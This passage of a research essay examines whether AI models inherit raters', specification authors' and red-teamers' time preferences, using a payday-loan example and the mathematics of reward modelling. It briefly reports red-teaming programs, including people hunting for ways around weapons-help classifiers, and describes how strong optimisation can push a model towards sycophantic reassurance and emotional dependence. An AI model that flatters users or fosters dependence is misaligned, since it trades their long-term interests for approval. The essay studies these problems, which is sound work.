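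This is good evidence that immediate approval can make a model short-sighted, but it provides little evidence about paid raters. If their judgments contributed to the main reward signal, they had helped restrain the model. The episode also doesn't show whether users lacked foresight or were impatient. Someone who clicks thumbs-up when ChatGPT encourages them to quit their job may believe that quitting will work out, or may suspect that it won't and enjoy the encouragement anyway. Unlike a rater, they are choosing for themselves, so present bias could affect the click directly.

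### How to tell impatience from poor foresight

Researchers could separate these causes by combining a test of raters' patience with the before-and-after ratings that Liang and colleagues used. They would first measure each rater's k, preferably several times and not near a payday. The raters would then compare pairs of answers about loans, jobs and diets, once with only the answers and once with a description of what happened to the user under each.

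If the raters are impatient, those with a higher discount rate (k) should favor quick relief more often, even after they learn the outcomes. If they lack foresight, k should predict little about their choices. Most of them, patient or not, would at first prefer whichever answer sounds better, then switch after seeing it work out badly. Repeating a few pairs in different words would reveal which raters had no settled view. Asking each rater both which answer is better and what the user probably wants would show who was following the user's presumed wishes.

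The description would have to cover the whole period, including the weeks in which the loan kept the user housed. Showing raters only the final bank balance would make the budgeting answer look better than it was. Even a complete account could bias the ratings if raters look back on it from the end. People appear to discount past gains as well as future ones, so raters may give little weight to a month of relief once it is over. This hardly mattered in the shopping experiment, because a television either has 8K resolution or does not. For advice about debt, it would be safer to give raters the full timeline as a forecast and ask which answer the user should receive today. Otherwise, a company that used hindsight ratings to correct for poor foresight could accidentally train its model to undervalue immediate needs.

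Such a study would need more raters than many projects employ. Suppose the true correlation between raters' patience and the patience of the advice they prefer is 0.3, and the tests of each have a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation would then be about 0.15 (0.3 × √(0.5 × 0.5)), and a study would need around 350 raters to have an 80% chance of detecting it. InstructGPT's 40 raters would have been far too few, but the 914 Outlier workers who answered Scale AI's survey would have been more than enough.

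## How specification authors and red-teamers set the time horizon

Specification authors can influence far more answers than a rater, whose patience can affect only the answers that rater compares. Companies use the specification to instruct human raters and to guide the models that now do some of the rating. Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to look beyond a user's immediate wants, but neither specifies how much weight the longer term should get, which leaves that judgment to the model. Red-teamers probably have less effect on a model's time horizon, since companies mostly ask them to find harms that appear within a single conversation.

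### How one sentence becomes thousands of ratings

A specification can influence a model through the people who rate its outputs. When OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024, it said it intended researchers and data labelers to use the document as guidelines for RLHF. A sentence about users' long-term interests could then change the ratings of everyone who followed it, regardless of their own patience.

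AI feedback replaces the people who judge answers with a model. Anthropic's explanation of Constitutional AI, reproduced on Longterm Wiki, describes a method in which the model judges answers against written principles. In the first version, from 2022, the model used 16 short principles to make about 183,000 comparisons, an average of more than 11,000 per principle. The people who wrote the principles could have reworded any of them in a minute.

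However, those comparisons only covered which answer was less harmful. Human raters still judged which was more helpful, and advice about a payday loan would mostly have been judged on helpfulness. The specification authors' view of the future can replace the raters' view only if the developer also uses AI feedback for ordinary advice. Anthropic now seems to do this to some extent. When it announced Claude's current constitution in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers.

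In that constitution, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to look beyond what a user wants right now and give "appropriate weight" to their long-term flourishing. Anthropic hasn't published exactly how it turns such sentences into ratings. Roughly, under the 2022 method, a model would read the sentence about flourishing, the question from the user who is $300 short on rent, and two answers, one recommending the loan and the other recommending asking the landlord for time. It would then estimate which answer fits the sentence better. If it gave the landlord answer a 70% chance, that 70% would go into the training data in place of a human's choice.

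A reward model that fits this estimate will score the landlord answer higher by

ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

The AI judge also applies the sentence to questions about credit cards, degrees and diets, so the reward model learns to favor later benefits in general, and the main model shifts towards answers that offer them. Forty human raters would disagree about some of these questions, and their leanings would partly cancel out, whereas a single AI judge's leanings affect every rating.

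The authors still don't control the result completely, because the judge has to decide what weight is "appropriate". Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude can draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about what makes someone a good presence in another person's life. A model gets its idea of that wisdom from internet text and from earlier rounds of training, which may have included human ratings. So raters' time preferences could reach a new model through the AI judge, even if no human rated the new model's answers. A more specific sentence would leave less room for this, but it would impose the authors' view more firmly.

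### What the two companies ask for

Askell and colleagues list several things for Claude to consider in a request, including the person's immediate desires, final goals, autonomy and wellbeing. For the user with the rent problem, the immediate desire is $300 by the due date, and the final goal is presumably to keep the apartment without going further into debt. Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If it disagrees with how a user wants to fix some code, for example, it can object but should then fix the code their way.

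The constitution is most explicit about time when it discusses engagement. Askell and colleagues warn that it is easy to build technology that "optimizes for people's short-term interest to their long-term detriment". They want people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good, not because they feel compelled. They accept reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but if they have said they want to improve, doing all the work for them is a disservice. Claude can also give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other people to turn to.

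OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand human intentions and values as well as specific instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the new version's core values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Harm minimization includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

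A commentary by Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contains the passages that bear most directly on time preference. OpenAI is equally critical of a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because the second replaces the person's judgment with its own. OpenAI instead wants the model to consider how the user might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to think for longer. For instance, the model can point out that someone might regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as their decision.

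OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to optimizing for the user's benefit instead of revenue or time on site that doesn't benefit them. In October 2025, OpenAI had already added a section on respecting real-world ties, which tells the model to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. The section has "root" authority, which means that neither users nor the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override it, according to the *Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a further update in August 2026 that clarified which relational interactions are appropriate for teenagers.

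### The payday loan under each specification

Both companies would probably want the model to answer the payday question in much the same way, by stating the $45 fee, mentioning that the landlord might agree to wait, and helping the user take out the loan if they choose to. The constitution and the Model Spec differ more in why the model should mention the later costs, and this could matter for some users.

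Suppose two people are considering borrowing $300 tonight and repaying $345 in two weeks. One discounts steeply but consistently, valuing any payment 15% less for every two weeks of delay. The other hardly discounts the future but has strong present bias, with a β of 0.85. Both value the repayment at about $293 tonight, so on discounting alone both would take the loan. But if asked a month ago, the steep discounter would have planned to borrow tonight, and the present-biased person would not.

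OpenAI's approach should help the present-biased person, who may return to their earlier plan once the model prompts them to think. The steep discounter can consider the same consequences at length and still borrow, and OpenAI gives the model little reason to object to a considered decision. Askell and colleagues give Claude a reason to care about the steep discounter's finances next year even if the user cares little about them. They also want Claude to avoid paternalism, so the difference would probably show up mainly in what Claude mentions first and how strongly it argues against the loan. Nobody seems to have tested whether the two companies' models differ in this way.

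Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Model Spec is that many of its examples are too easy and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The angry email, for example, is easy because most people would agree that sleeping on it is wise, and waiting until morning usually does no harm. But if the user puts off the payday decision, the rent might be late.

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* proposes specification text that might help here. It describes the model as "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker" and says the model will often need to ask clarifying questions first. A model could ask whether the landlord has ever accepted late rent, and whether the user will have $345 to spare in two weeks. The answers might settle the matter, so the model wouldn't have to weigh the present against the future. The paper also warns that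 a model that raises too many considerations can be annoying or seem to push an agenda.

The business that deploys a model can also affect how much the user hears about the future. Askell and colleagues compare this business to an employer and let it confine Claude to its core purpose, as long as there could be a legitimate reason. A payday lender could therefore set up a chatbot that explains its loans but declines to discuss budgeting. In a similar example about an airline, they expect Claude to tell the customer that it can't discuss the subject. OpenAI also ranks developers' instructions above users'. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI said it trusted that developers who restrict users too much would lose business. This may be optimistic for payday lending, since someone who needs $300 by tomorrow is unlikely to compare lenders by how forthcoming their chatbots are.

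For society as a whole, Askell and colleagues want humanity to avoid "irrecoverable mistakes" during the transition to powerful AI, and hope Claude will help compress decades of scientific progress into a few years. OpenAI warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". These aims give some weight to people not yet born, but they don't tell a model how to advise a voter on a carbon tax that would cost people now and benefit people in 2100. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sets a discount rate for personal decisions or for those that affect later generations.

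### What we know about the authors

Anthropic's constitution lists Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors, and Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky as the other named authors. The author list also mentions several Claude models and many other contributors, and the acknowledgements include external reviewers.

Askell and Carlsmith are philosophers. Askell wrote a doctoral thesis on infinite ethics, which asks how to compare worlds with infinitely many people. Carlsmith previously worked on risks from AI at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that Karnofsky co-founded. Kaplan trained as a physicist and Olah studies the inner workings of neural networks. Both are co-founders of Anthropic.

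We can't infer any of these people's discount rates from their age, education or income, because the surveys show that these predict an individual's patience poorly. Their published work is better evidence, though of a different kind of time preference. Karnofsky has argued at length that this could be the most important century for humanity's whole future, and Carlsmith has written sympathetically about giving great weight to future generations, but someone with these views could still think a stranger should take the payday loan.

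Press coverage hasn't added much on this point. *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026), published in the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, profiles the ethicists behind the 84-page constitution. But we can't infer how patient people are from whether they think morality is objective.

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec under its own name. Several employees have discussed it in public, including Joanne Jang and Laurentia Romaniuk of the company's model behavior team, but this doesn't show who wrote the passages about regret and reflection.

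A small group of authors could easily have unusual preferences. If Anthropic had picked five people at random, their average patience would typically differ from the population's by about 0.45 standard deviations (1/√5), compared with 0.16 for 40 randomly chosen raters. Anthropic didn't pick its authors at random, though, and colleagues and reviewers may have removed some of their quirks. The authors were also trying to describe how a model should treat other people, which may have little to do with how they handle their own money. Anyone can also read what they wrote and object to it, whereas few outsiders see raters' instructions or individual judgments.

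Raters may also have influenced the constitution indirectly, through the Claude models that contributed to it. Anthropic trained earlier Claude models partly on human feedback, so if those models suggested wording about users' long-term interests, that wording could reflect some of the raters' leanings. We don't know what the models contributed.

### Attempts to let the public contribute

Both companies have asked the public to help decide how models should behave, though little of what they reported concerned time. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 American adults, roughly representative in age, gender, income and region, submitted 1,127 proposed rules for a chatbot and cast more than 38,000 votes on one another's proposals. Anthropic then turned the proposals with broad support into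 a constitution and trained a small model on it.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described behavior to encourage than behavior to avoid. None of these differences concerns how to weigh the present against the future. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's and performed about as well on language and math tests. The researchers didn't measure whether its time preference changed.

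The way Anthropic selected statements also makes this kind of exercise unlikely to settle questions about time. Someone might propose that a chatbot should always encourage people to save. If patient participants mostly agreed and impatient ones mostly disagreed, the statement would lack broad support and Anthropic would leave it out of the constitution. The model's behavior would then depend on what it had learned about saving elsewhere.

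In August 2025, OpenAI reported on a similar project, which it calls collective alignment. It asked just over 1,000 people around the world to rank answers to contested questions, compared their views with the Model Spec, and revised some passages. The disagreements it discussed included tailored political content and erotica for adults, and again neither is about time preference.

Anthropic has since consulted far more people, but without giving them a vote on the constitution. According to its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, and many said they wanted more time for life outside work. One worker in Colombia described being able to cook with their mother instead of finishing tasks. These answers are useful evidence about what users value, but Claude users may be more or less patient than the wider public.

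### What companies ask red-teamers to find

The best public data on red-teamers comes from Anthropic's 2022 study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Its crowdworkers were unusually well educated and could choose their own topics. They made almost 39,000 attempts to get a model to behave badly. Reviewers sorted a sample of these attempts into categories. Discrimination, hate speech and violence were among the most common, and no category covered dependence on the chatbot or loss of skills.

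OpenAI used a more international group to test GPT-4o in 2024. Its more than 100 outside red-teamers came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. We can't tell from this how patient they were, but a red-teamer's discount rate matters very little when the task is to see whether a model will produce hate speech.

The company's choice of task probably matters much more than the personal characteristics of red-teamers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describe a program in which hundreds of people competed for rewards by looking for ways around the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Preventing such help is worthwhile, but it teaches a model nothing about debt or diets. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated system for this work had met the goal of matching or exceeding the participants' collective ability to find weaknesses.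 As companies automate more of this testing, red-teamers' personal characteristics will matter even less.

This emphasis on acute harms doesn't necessarily make a model favor the short term. But if red-teamers never look for user dependence, nobody adds corrected examples that discourage it, and the model keeps whatever habits it already had. Ratings from users who enjoy flattery could then make those habits worse.

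### Whether slow harms are harder to find

Red-teamers probably find acute harms more easily than slow ones, because a slow harm takes many conversations to appear. Suppose an acute harm appears in 1% of conversations. A team that holds 500 conversations has a 99% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.99^500). Now suppose a slow harm affects 1% of users, but only after 30 daily conversations. The team can simulate only 16 users for that long with 500 conversations, so its chance of seeing the harm falls to about 15% (1 − 0.99^16). These rates are invented, but slow harms would be harder to find at any similar rate.

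The calculation also assumes that a red-teamer would recognize the harm. Hate speech is visible in the model's answer, but a student could gradually lose the ability to write an essay even though every answer looks excellent. A red-teamer who pretends to be a student for a month can't measure that loss, because they don't actually lose the skill.

Emotional dependence is easier to detect because people talk about it. During early tests of GPT-4o, OpenAI noticed users speaking to the model as if they had formed a bond with it. One user told it that this was their last day together. OpenAI said such cases seemed harmless but called for study over longer periods. So early testing can catch the first signs of a slow harm, even if it can't show how the harm develops.

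Rath, Armstrong and Gorman (2025), in *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots*, offer more evidence that slow harms are detectable. They note that signs of one-sided emotional attachment often emerge gradually and in private conversations. They used an existing language model to check for these signs as conversations unfolded, and tested it on 30 artificial dialogues, some of which involved unhealthy attachment. With a suitable decision rule, the model caught all the unhealthy dialogues without false alarms, usually within the first few exchanges.

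That is encouraging, but 30 dialogues is a small test, and signs of attachment are probably clearer in dialogues that researchers create to illustrate them. Real attachment may develop over months of conversations that each look innocent. Other researchers have begun to build benchmarks from real users' conversations to test whether models encourage intimacy, dependence or prolonged use. These benchmarks should show how well detection works outside artificial examples.

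Debt can also cause harm slowly. Suppose the user takes out the payday loan, can't repay it, and asks the model every two weeks whether to pay $45 to extend it. Each time, extending may look better than defaulting, and a red-teamer who reads only one of these answers might find nothing wrong with it. After twelve extensions, the user has paid $540 in fees and still owes $345. A model that remembers earlier conversations could notice the pattern by the second or third request. The new Model Spec covers how a model should use memories to understand what people want, so OpenAI could test for this by giving red-teamers a user with a six-month history instead of a single question.

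## How training combines raters who weigh the future differently

Even if raters judge advice by their own time preference, a model inherits that preference only if it survives training. This fourth premise of the argument depends on how training combines raters who disagree. Training can in theory turn a slim majority among the raters into the answer a model gives almost every time, but models trained on different groups' ratings have differed only slightly. The premise is plausible, but no study appears to have tested it with time preference.

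### How a reward model adds up a mixed pool

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts the gap between two answers' scores into the chance that a rater prefers one of them:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_B − r_A)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a rater prefers B, and scoring B 1 point higher means a 73% chance. Training fits the scores to the raters' choices, but each answer gets only one score, so the formula can't represent disagreement between two kinds of rater.

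Suppose that answer A brings a user a benefit worth 1 now, and answer B brings one worth 1.5 in a year. Patient raters multiply a benefit by 0.9 for each year of delay, so they value B at 1.35, while impatient raters multiply it by 0.5 and value B at 0.75. Nobody chooses with perfect consistency, so assume each rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in value multiplied by 5 to set how consistently they pick the answer they value more. The scaled difference is 5 × 0.35 = 1.75 for patient raters, who pick B 85% of the time, and 5 × −0.25 = −1.25 for impatient raters, who pick it 22% of the time.

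If a share s of the pool is patient, the share of all choices that go to B is

0.85s + 0.22(1 − s)

B's share of the choices passes 50% when s is about 0.44. The reward model scores A higher below that point and B higher above it. In a pool that is half patient and half impatient, B gets 54% of the choices, and its score is higher than A's by only ln(0.54 / 0.46), or about 0.16.

The patient raters' preferred answer can win even when they make up less than half the pool, because they care more about this choice and so choose more consistently. If all raters always picked the answer they valued more, the winning answer would change when patient raters reached 50% of the pool. That threshold would be 42% if a company could average the raters' valuations directly. The reward model's result is therefore a compromise between counting raters and adding up how strongly they feel.

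*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) treats preference training as a kind of election and proves that majority vote comes close to maximizing agreement with the whole population when each question has two options and there are enough ratings. However, this measure of agreement gives a mild preference the same weight as a strong one. The proof also assumes that the ratings are a random sample of the population's views, an assumption that no commercial rater pool is likely to meet.

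The mix of raters affects the verdict only on fairly close questions. If B's benefit is worth less than 1.11, even patient raters prefer A, and if it is worth more than 2, even impatient raters prefer B. In either case, a company could replace all its raters without changing the verdict.

### How a slim majority becomes the usual answer

A 54% majority gives B only a small lead in the reward model, but the last step of training can greatly exaggerate it. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out what the standard training objective would produce if training reached its optimum. With two possible answers, their result amounts to

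odds of B in the final model = odds of B in the starting model × (p / (1 − p))^(1/λ)

where p is the share of raters' choices that go to B, and λ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. (Most papers call this weight β, which has nothing to do with the β of present bias.) Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set it between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. If 80% of raters prefer an answer and λ is 0.1, a model that started out even would give that answer 99.9999% of the time.

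When we apply the formula to the pool of patient and impatient raters, an even start means the starting model gives A and B equally often.

| Patient raters | Raters' choices for B | Final model gives B (even start, λ = 0.1) | Final model gives B (even start, λ = 0.01) | Final model gives B (starts at 10%, λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 3% | under 0.01% | 0.3% |
| 40% | 47% | 26% | under 0.01% | 4% |
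| 50% | 54% | 82% | over 99.99% | 33% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% | 87% |
| 70% | 66% | 99.9% | over 99.99% | 99% |

Modest differences between rater pools could therefore change a model's answers a great deal on close questions. Suppose a company moves its rating work from a country where half of the raters count as patient to a typical less patient country, where average patience is 0.37 standard deviations lower. About 36% of the new raters would count as patient. If the model started out equally likely to give either answer and λ were 0.1, it would go from giving B 82% of the time to about 11%.

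The starting model limits this effect. In the last column, a model that began by giving B 10% of the time gives it a third of the time after training on an evenly split pool, although most of the raters' choices went to B. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which the starting model gives one answer 99% of the time and still gives it almost always after training, whatever the minority prefers. The paper reports this in experiments with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. So if internet text has made a model lean heavily towards quick relief, moderately patient raters may not be able to correct it.

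Without the penalty, the starting model would offer no protection. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that the best strategy would then be to give the top-scoring answer every time, even if it scored only slightly higher than the others. A developer who chooses λ is therefore partly choosing how much weight the raters' time preferences get relative to those in the internet text, probably without thinking of it that way.

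Real training departs from the formula because reward models make mistakes and training usually stops short of the optimum. Tone can also easily overturn a lead of 0.15. If raters prefer a warm tone 60% of the time when all else is equal, warmth adds about 0.41 to an answer's score, so a warmly written A would beat a cold B. Style might therefore matter more than the mix of raters, even on the questions where that mix matters most.

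*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) identifies another way for the result to differ from what most raters want. Strong optimization favors whatever is common among the highest-scoring answers, which may not be what scores best on average. As an invented example, suppose the reward model's scores average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 for answers recommending patience, and 0 with a standard deviation of 1 for answers offering relief, because some of the latter are very reassuring and others sound reckless. If the starting model produces both kinds equally often, about 93% of the answers scoring above 1.5 offer relief. A model pushed hard towards high scores would learn to reassure people, even though the reward model slightly favors patience on average. A developer could check for this problem by looking at the top-scoring answers to questions about debt.

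Slocum and colleagues point out that exaggerating the majority helps to recover the right answer when disagreement is just noise. They note that other researchers attribute much of the disagreement in Anthropic's early dataset to chance. If raters split 54 to 46 on the payday question because they were tired, following the majority loses nothing of value, but it does lose something if 46% of people have a considered reason to want relief first.

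Slocum and colleagues propose a training method that can preserve the split among raters by separating the reward for varied answers from the penalty for moving away from the starting model. At one setting, if the starting model gives each answer equally often, the trained model would give each about as often as raters prefer it, although in their tests quality suffered when they increased variety too much. This makes sense for a question like how to reduce income inequality, where a range of views is informative. For personal advice, two people with the same debt could get opposite recommendations by chance, regardless of how patient each of them is.

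### Why a pool of consistent raters can look present-biased

Across questions with different delays, the average of the raters' valuations doesn't follow exponential discounting, even though both kinds of rater in the example discount exponentially and so never reverse a plan.

Over one year, patient raters value a benefit at 0.9 of its full worth and impatient raters at 0.5, which averages 0.70. Over ten years, the values are 0.9^10 = 0.349 and 0.5^10 = 0.001, which average 0.175. That is equivalent to an annual factor of 0.84, the tenth root of 0.175, so the group looks much more patient over ten years than over one. The impatient raters give almost no weight to benefits ten or eleven years away, so the patient raters determine how the group compares the two.

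The last column of this table shows a hyperbolic discounter, with k set at 0.43 per year to match the group's average at one year.

| Delay | Average value of a benefit worth 1 | Implied annual factor | Hyperbolic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.700 | 0.70 | 0.700 |
| 5 years | 0.311 | 0.79 | 0.318 |
| 10 years | 0.175 | 0.84 | 0.189 |
| 20 years | 0.061 | 0.87 | 0.104 |
| 50 years | 0.003 | 0.89 | 0.045 |

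For the first ten years, the raters' average valuation is hard to distinguish from a hyperbolic discount curve. With a wider spread of raters, the match can be exact. If each rater discounts exponentially, and discount rates across the population follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average valuation of a reward A after a delay D is A / (1 + kD).

The economist Martin Weitzman used this kind of averaging to argue that governments should discount the far future at the lowest plausible rate. In 2001, he published a survey of more than 2,000 economists, who on average favored a rate of about 4% a year for public projects. When he averaged their discount factors instead of their rates, the implied rate fell towards zero over the coming centuries.

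Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv later proved that groups can't easily avoid this. If members have different discount rates, any rule for combining their preferences must either let one person decide, sometimes reject a plan that everyone prefers, or produce choices that change as time passes. It is tempting to think that a company could escape by training its model to use a compromise factor of 0.7. But consider a plan that pays a user 47 now, costs 140 in a year and pays 100 in two years:

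- Patient raters value it at 47 − 126 + 81 = 2.
- Impatient raters value it at 47 − 70 + 25 = 2.
- At a factor of 0.7, it is worth 47 − 98 + 49 = −2.

Everyone in the pool would accept the plan, yet the compromise model would advise against it.

A reward model averages choices rather than valuations, but it can show the same reversal. Suppose the evenly split pool compares a benefit of 1 now with 1.4 in a year. About 48% of choices favor waiting, so the reward model scores the immediate benefit slightly higher. If both benefits are delayed by ten years, 56% of choices favor waiting. A model that initially recommends each option equally often, then is optimized against this reward model with λ at 0.1, would recommend waiting 35% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second.

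Anyone who tested such a model would probably conclude that it had inherited present bias from its raters, although none of them has any. The company might then try to hire raters who stick to their plans, but this would change nothing because its current raters already do. It would need to look at each rater's choices separately to find the real cause.

### Why ratings can hide what a rater values

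Even with unlimited data, a company that knows its raters are impatient can fail to correct for it by inferring what they really value and then applying a more suitable discount rate. Skalse and Abate (2025) prove this in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, which studies methods for inferring people's goals from what they do.

Their main example is a hyperbolic discounter who is thinking of joining a gym. Joining costs 1, exercising costs 16 one step later, and the benefits are worth 30 one step after that. With a discount function of 1/(1 + t), the whole plan is worth

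−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so it looks worthwhile at the start. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and they would rather go home. A resolute person sticks to the plan and exercises. A naive one joins and then goes home. A sophisticated one foresees this and never joins. All three have the same goals and the same discount function, so an observer has to know which kind of person they are watching before they can infer anything from the unused membership.

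Skalse and Abate then show that the problem remains even when the observer knows this. In almost any environment with a limited number of steps, every set of goals has an alternative that leads to the same behavior but calls for different advice at a different discount rate. Standard methods don't account for this difficulty because they assume exponential discounting, under which the three kinds of gym-goer would all behave alike.

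The theorem concerns people acting over several steps, not raters comparing answers, but ratings can be ambiguous in a similar way. An impatient rater who thinks B's benefit is worth 1.5 and a patient rater who thinks it is worth only 0.83 both value it at 0.75 today. Both pick B 22% of the time, so their ratings look identical. If the company assumes the patient rater is impatient, it will "correct" for an impatience that doesn't exist and push the model towards advice the rater had good reason to doubt.

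Varying the delay would help to distinguish the impatient rater from the skeptical one. If B's benefit came immediately, the impatient rater would pick B 92% of the time and the skeptical rater only 30%. Feedback datasets rarely contain versions of the same answer that differ only in the delay.

### Whether group differences survive training

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether a group's leanings reach the finished model. The researchers asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate answers to prompts related to gender. They then fine-tuned separate copies of seven small and medium-sized models on ratings from contrasting groups. Everyone rated answers from the same set, and the groups in each contrast contributed the same number of ratings. The researchers used direct preference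 optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. The models trained on these ratings differed in the expected direction, but not by much. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's, while training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered the score by 0.242, about seven times as much. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'.

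So changing the raters does change a model, at least slightly. The effect was probably small because people within each group also disagreed a great deal. Patience likewise varies much more within countries than between them, so a study that sorted raters by nationality might find an equally small effect, while one that sorted them by measured patience should find a larger effect if feedback does encode raters' time preferences.

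How the researchers handled disagreement among raters affected toxicity more than whose ratings they used. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for training on the majority verdict and 0.039 for training only on answers that all raters agreed about. The extra data from keeping every rating can't fully explain the difference, because averaging the ratings, which leaves one per answer, reduced toxicity by 0.229. This suggests that a company could change its model's time preference by settling disagreements before training, without hiring new raters.

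The effects were also specific. Training on women's ratings of toxicity rather than men's didn't change a model's emotional awareness. If time preference works the same way, impatient ratings of career advice might not affect advice about loans. But Mráz and Shenk's activation edits shifted the model's choices about money even though the researchers hadn't used any such choices to develop them, so time preference may spread more easily from one kind of question to another.

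Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, looked at the two stages of training separately. They used two feedback datasets to work out which of 21 principles, such as rejecting cruelty and being helpful, human raters favored when two conflicted. They then compared the raters' order of priorities with the models'. A discrepancy of 0% means the two orders are the same, and 50% is about what two unrelated orders would give.

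| Compared with the human raters | Anthropic's harmlessness data | PKU-SafeRLHF data |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models trained on the data | 14% and 21% | 16% and 16% |
| Language models before RLHF | 69% and 39% | 51% and 42% |
| The same models after RLHF | 71% and 44% | 52% and 48% |

Each pair of figures is for a Llama model and a Mistral model. The reward models learned the raters' priorities fairly well, but the language models trained with them moved no closer to those priorities. If this were typical, raters' time preferences would shape the reward model but not the language model trained with it.

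That conclusion would be too strong, because Buyl and colleagues measured the language models' priorities by asking them to judge pairs of answers. Training changes what a model writes, but its writing could change considerably while its judgments stay the same. The Llama model also seems to have been a very poor judge to begin with. When all the relevant principles favored the same answer in the Anthropic data, it picked the other one 66% of the time, which is worse than chance. A better test would compare the advice that models write before and after training.

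### Whether models agree with some raters more than others

Two other studies compared finished models with different groups of raters. They provide only indirect evidence, because the models were not trained on those raters' judgments.

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared three models' labels with those of human annotators on whether texts were toxic, offensive or polite. The annotators' demographic traits made little difference to whether the models agreed with them, with estimated probabilities of agreement ranging only from 0.46 to 0.55. Education, the trait most reliably linked to patience, had no consistent effect, as models agreed less with college graduates about offensiveness but more with them about politeness. How much the annotators disagreed among themselves was by far the best predictor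 of whether a model agreed with an annotator.

This is mildly reassuring about demographics in general, but it is little evidence about patience. College graduates could agree with everyone else about rude emails and still give different advice about debt. A model could also match one group more closely on the few texts where groups truly differ, and the overall figures would barely change.

In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) compared four small models with annotators from different regions. The models were generally least similar to men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa, although this was the largest group in the pool. About 22% of these men were among the quarter of annotators most similar to a model, compared with about 29% of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. The researchers suspect that the bias comes from the internet text used in pretraining, and they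 warn that recruiting more annotators from a neglected group may not fix it.

They could be right, but their study can't show it, because the models never trained on these annotators' labels. The pattern also became much less consistent when they profiled the models on the dataset the annotators had labeled. One of the Llama models was then more similar to the young African men than to most other groups. Different models may also look alike partly because the method reduces each one to three numbers.

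### Training a chosen attitude to risk

Researchers have deliberately changed a closely related economic preference, the willingness to take risks. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between portfolios with different expected returns and risks. All of them were risk averse, but the strength of their aversion varied almost fourfold. This variation suggests that developers' choices of data and training methods can lead to different economic preferences, but it doesn't show which choices are responsible.

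Buchanan and Foster then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two risk attitudes of their own choosing. They calculated how strongly someone with the target attitude would favor each portfolio and trained the model to match. For a target of 0.0001, which is close to indifference to risk, the trained model's measured aversion was 0.000087. For a target of 0.0045, it was 0.00456. These tests used portfolios that the model had not seen in training. (The paper puts both targets inside the 95% confidence intervals, but its own standard errors put them just outside. The misses are tiny.)

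So a model can learn a chosen economic preference quite precisely, and there is no obvious reason a discount rate would be harder to train into a model than an attitude to risk. But Buchanan and Foster note that their procedure differs from learning from human comparisons. They gave the model exact targets for every choice, whereas raters' time preferences would be mixed with their views on tone, accuracy and everything else.

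*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) tested something closer to the way raters influence a model. The researchers used a formula with a chosen risk attitude to pick between pairs of lotteries, then trained models on those choices, in some cases with DPO. The formula stood in for a rater whose preferences they knew exactly. Training on its choices shifted the models' risk attitudes more reliably than putting instructions or examples in the prompt.

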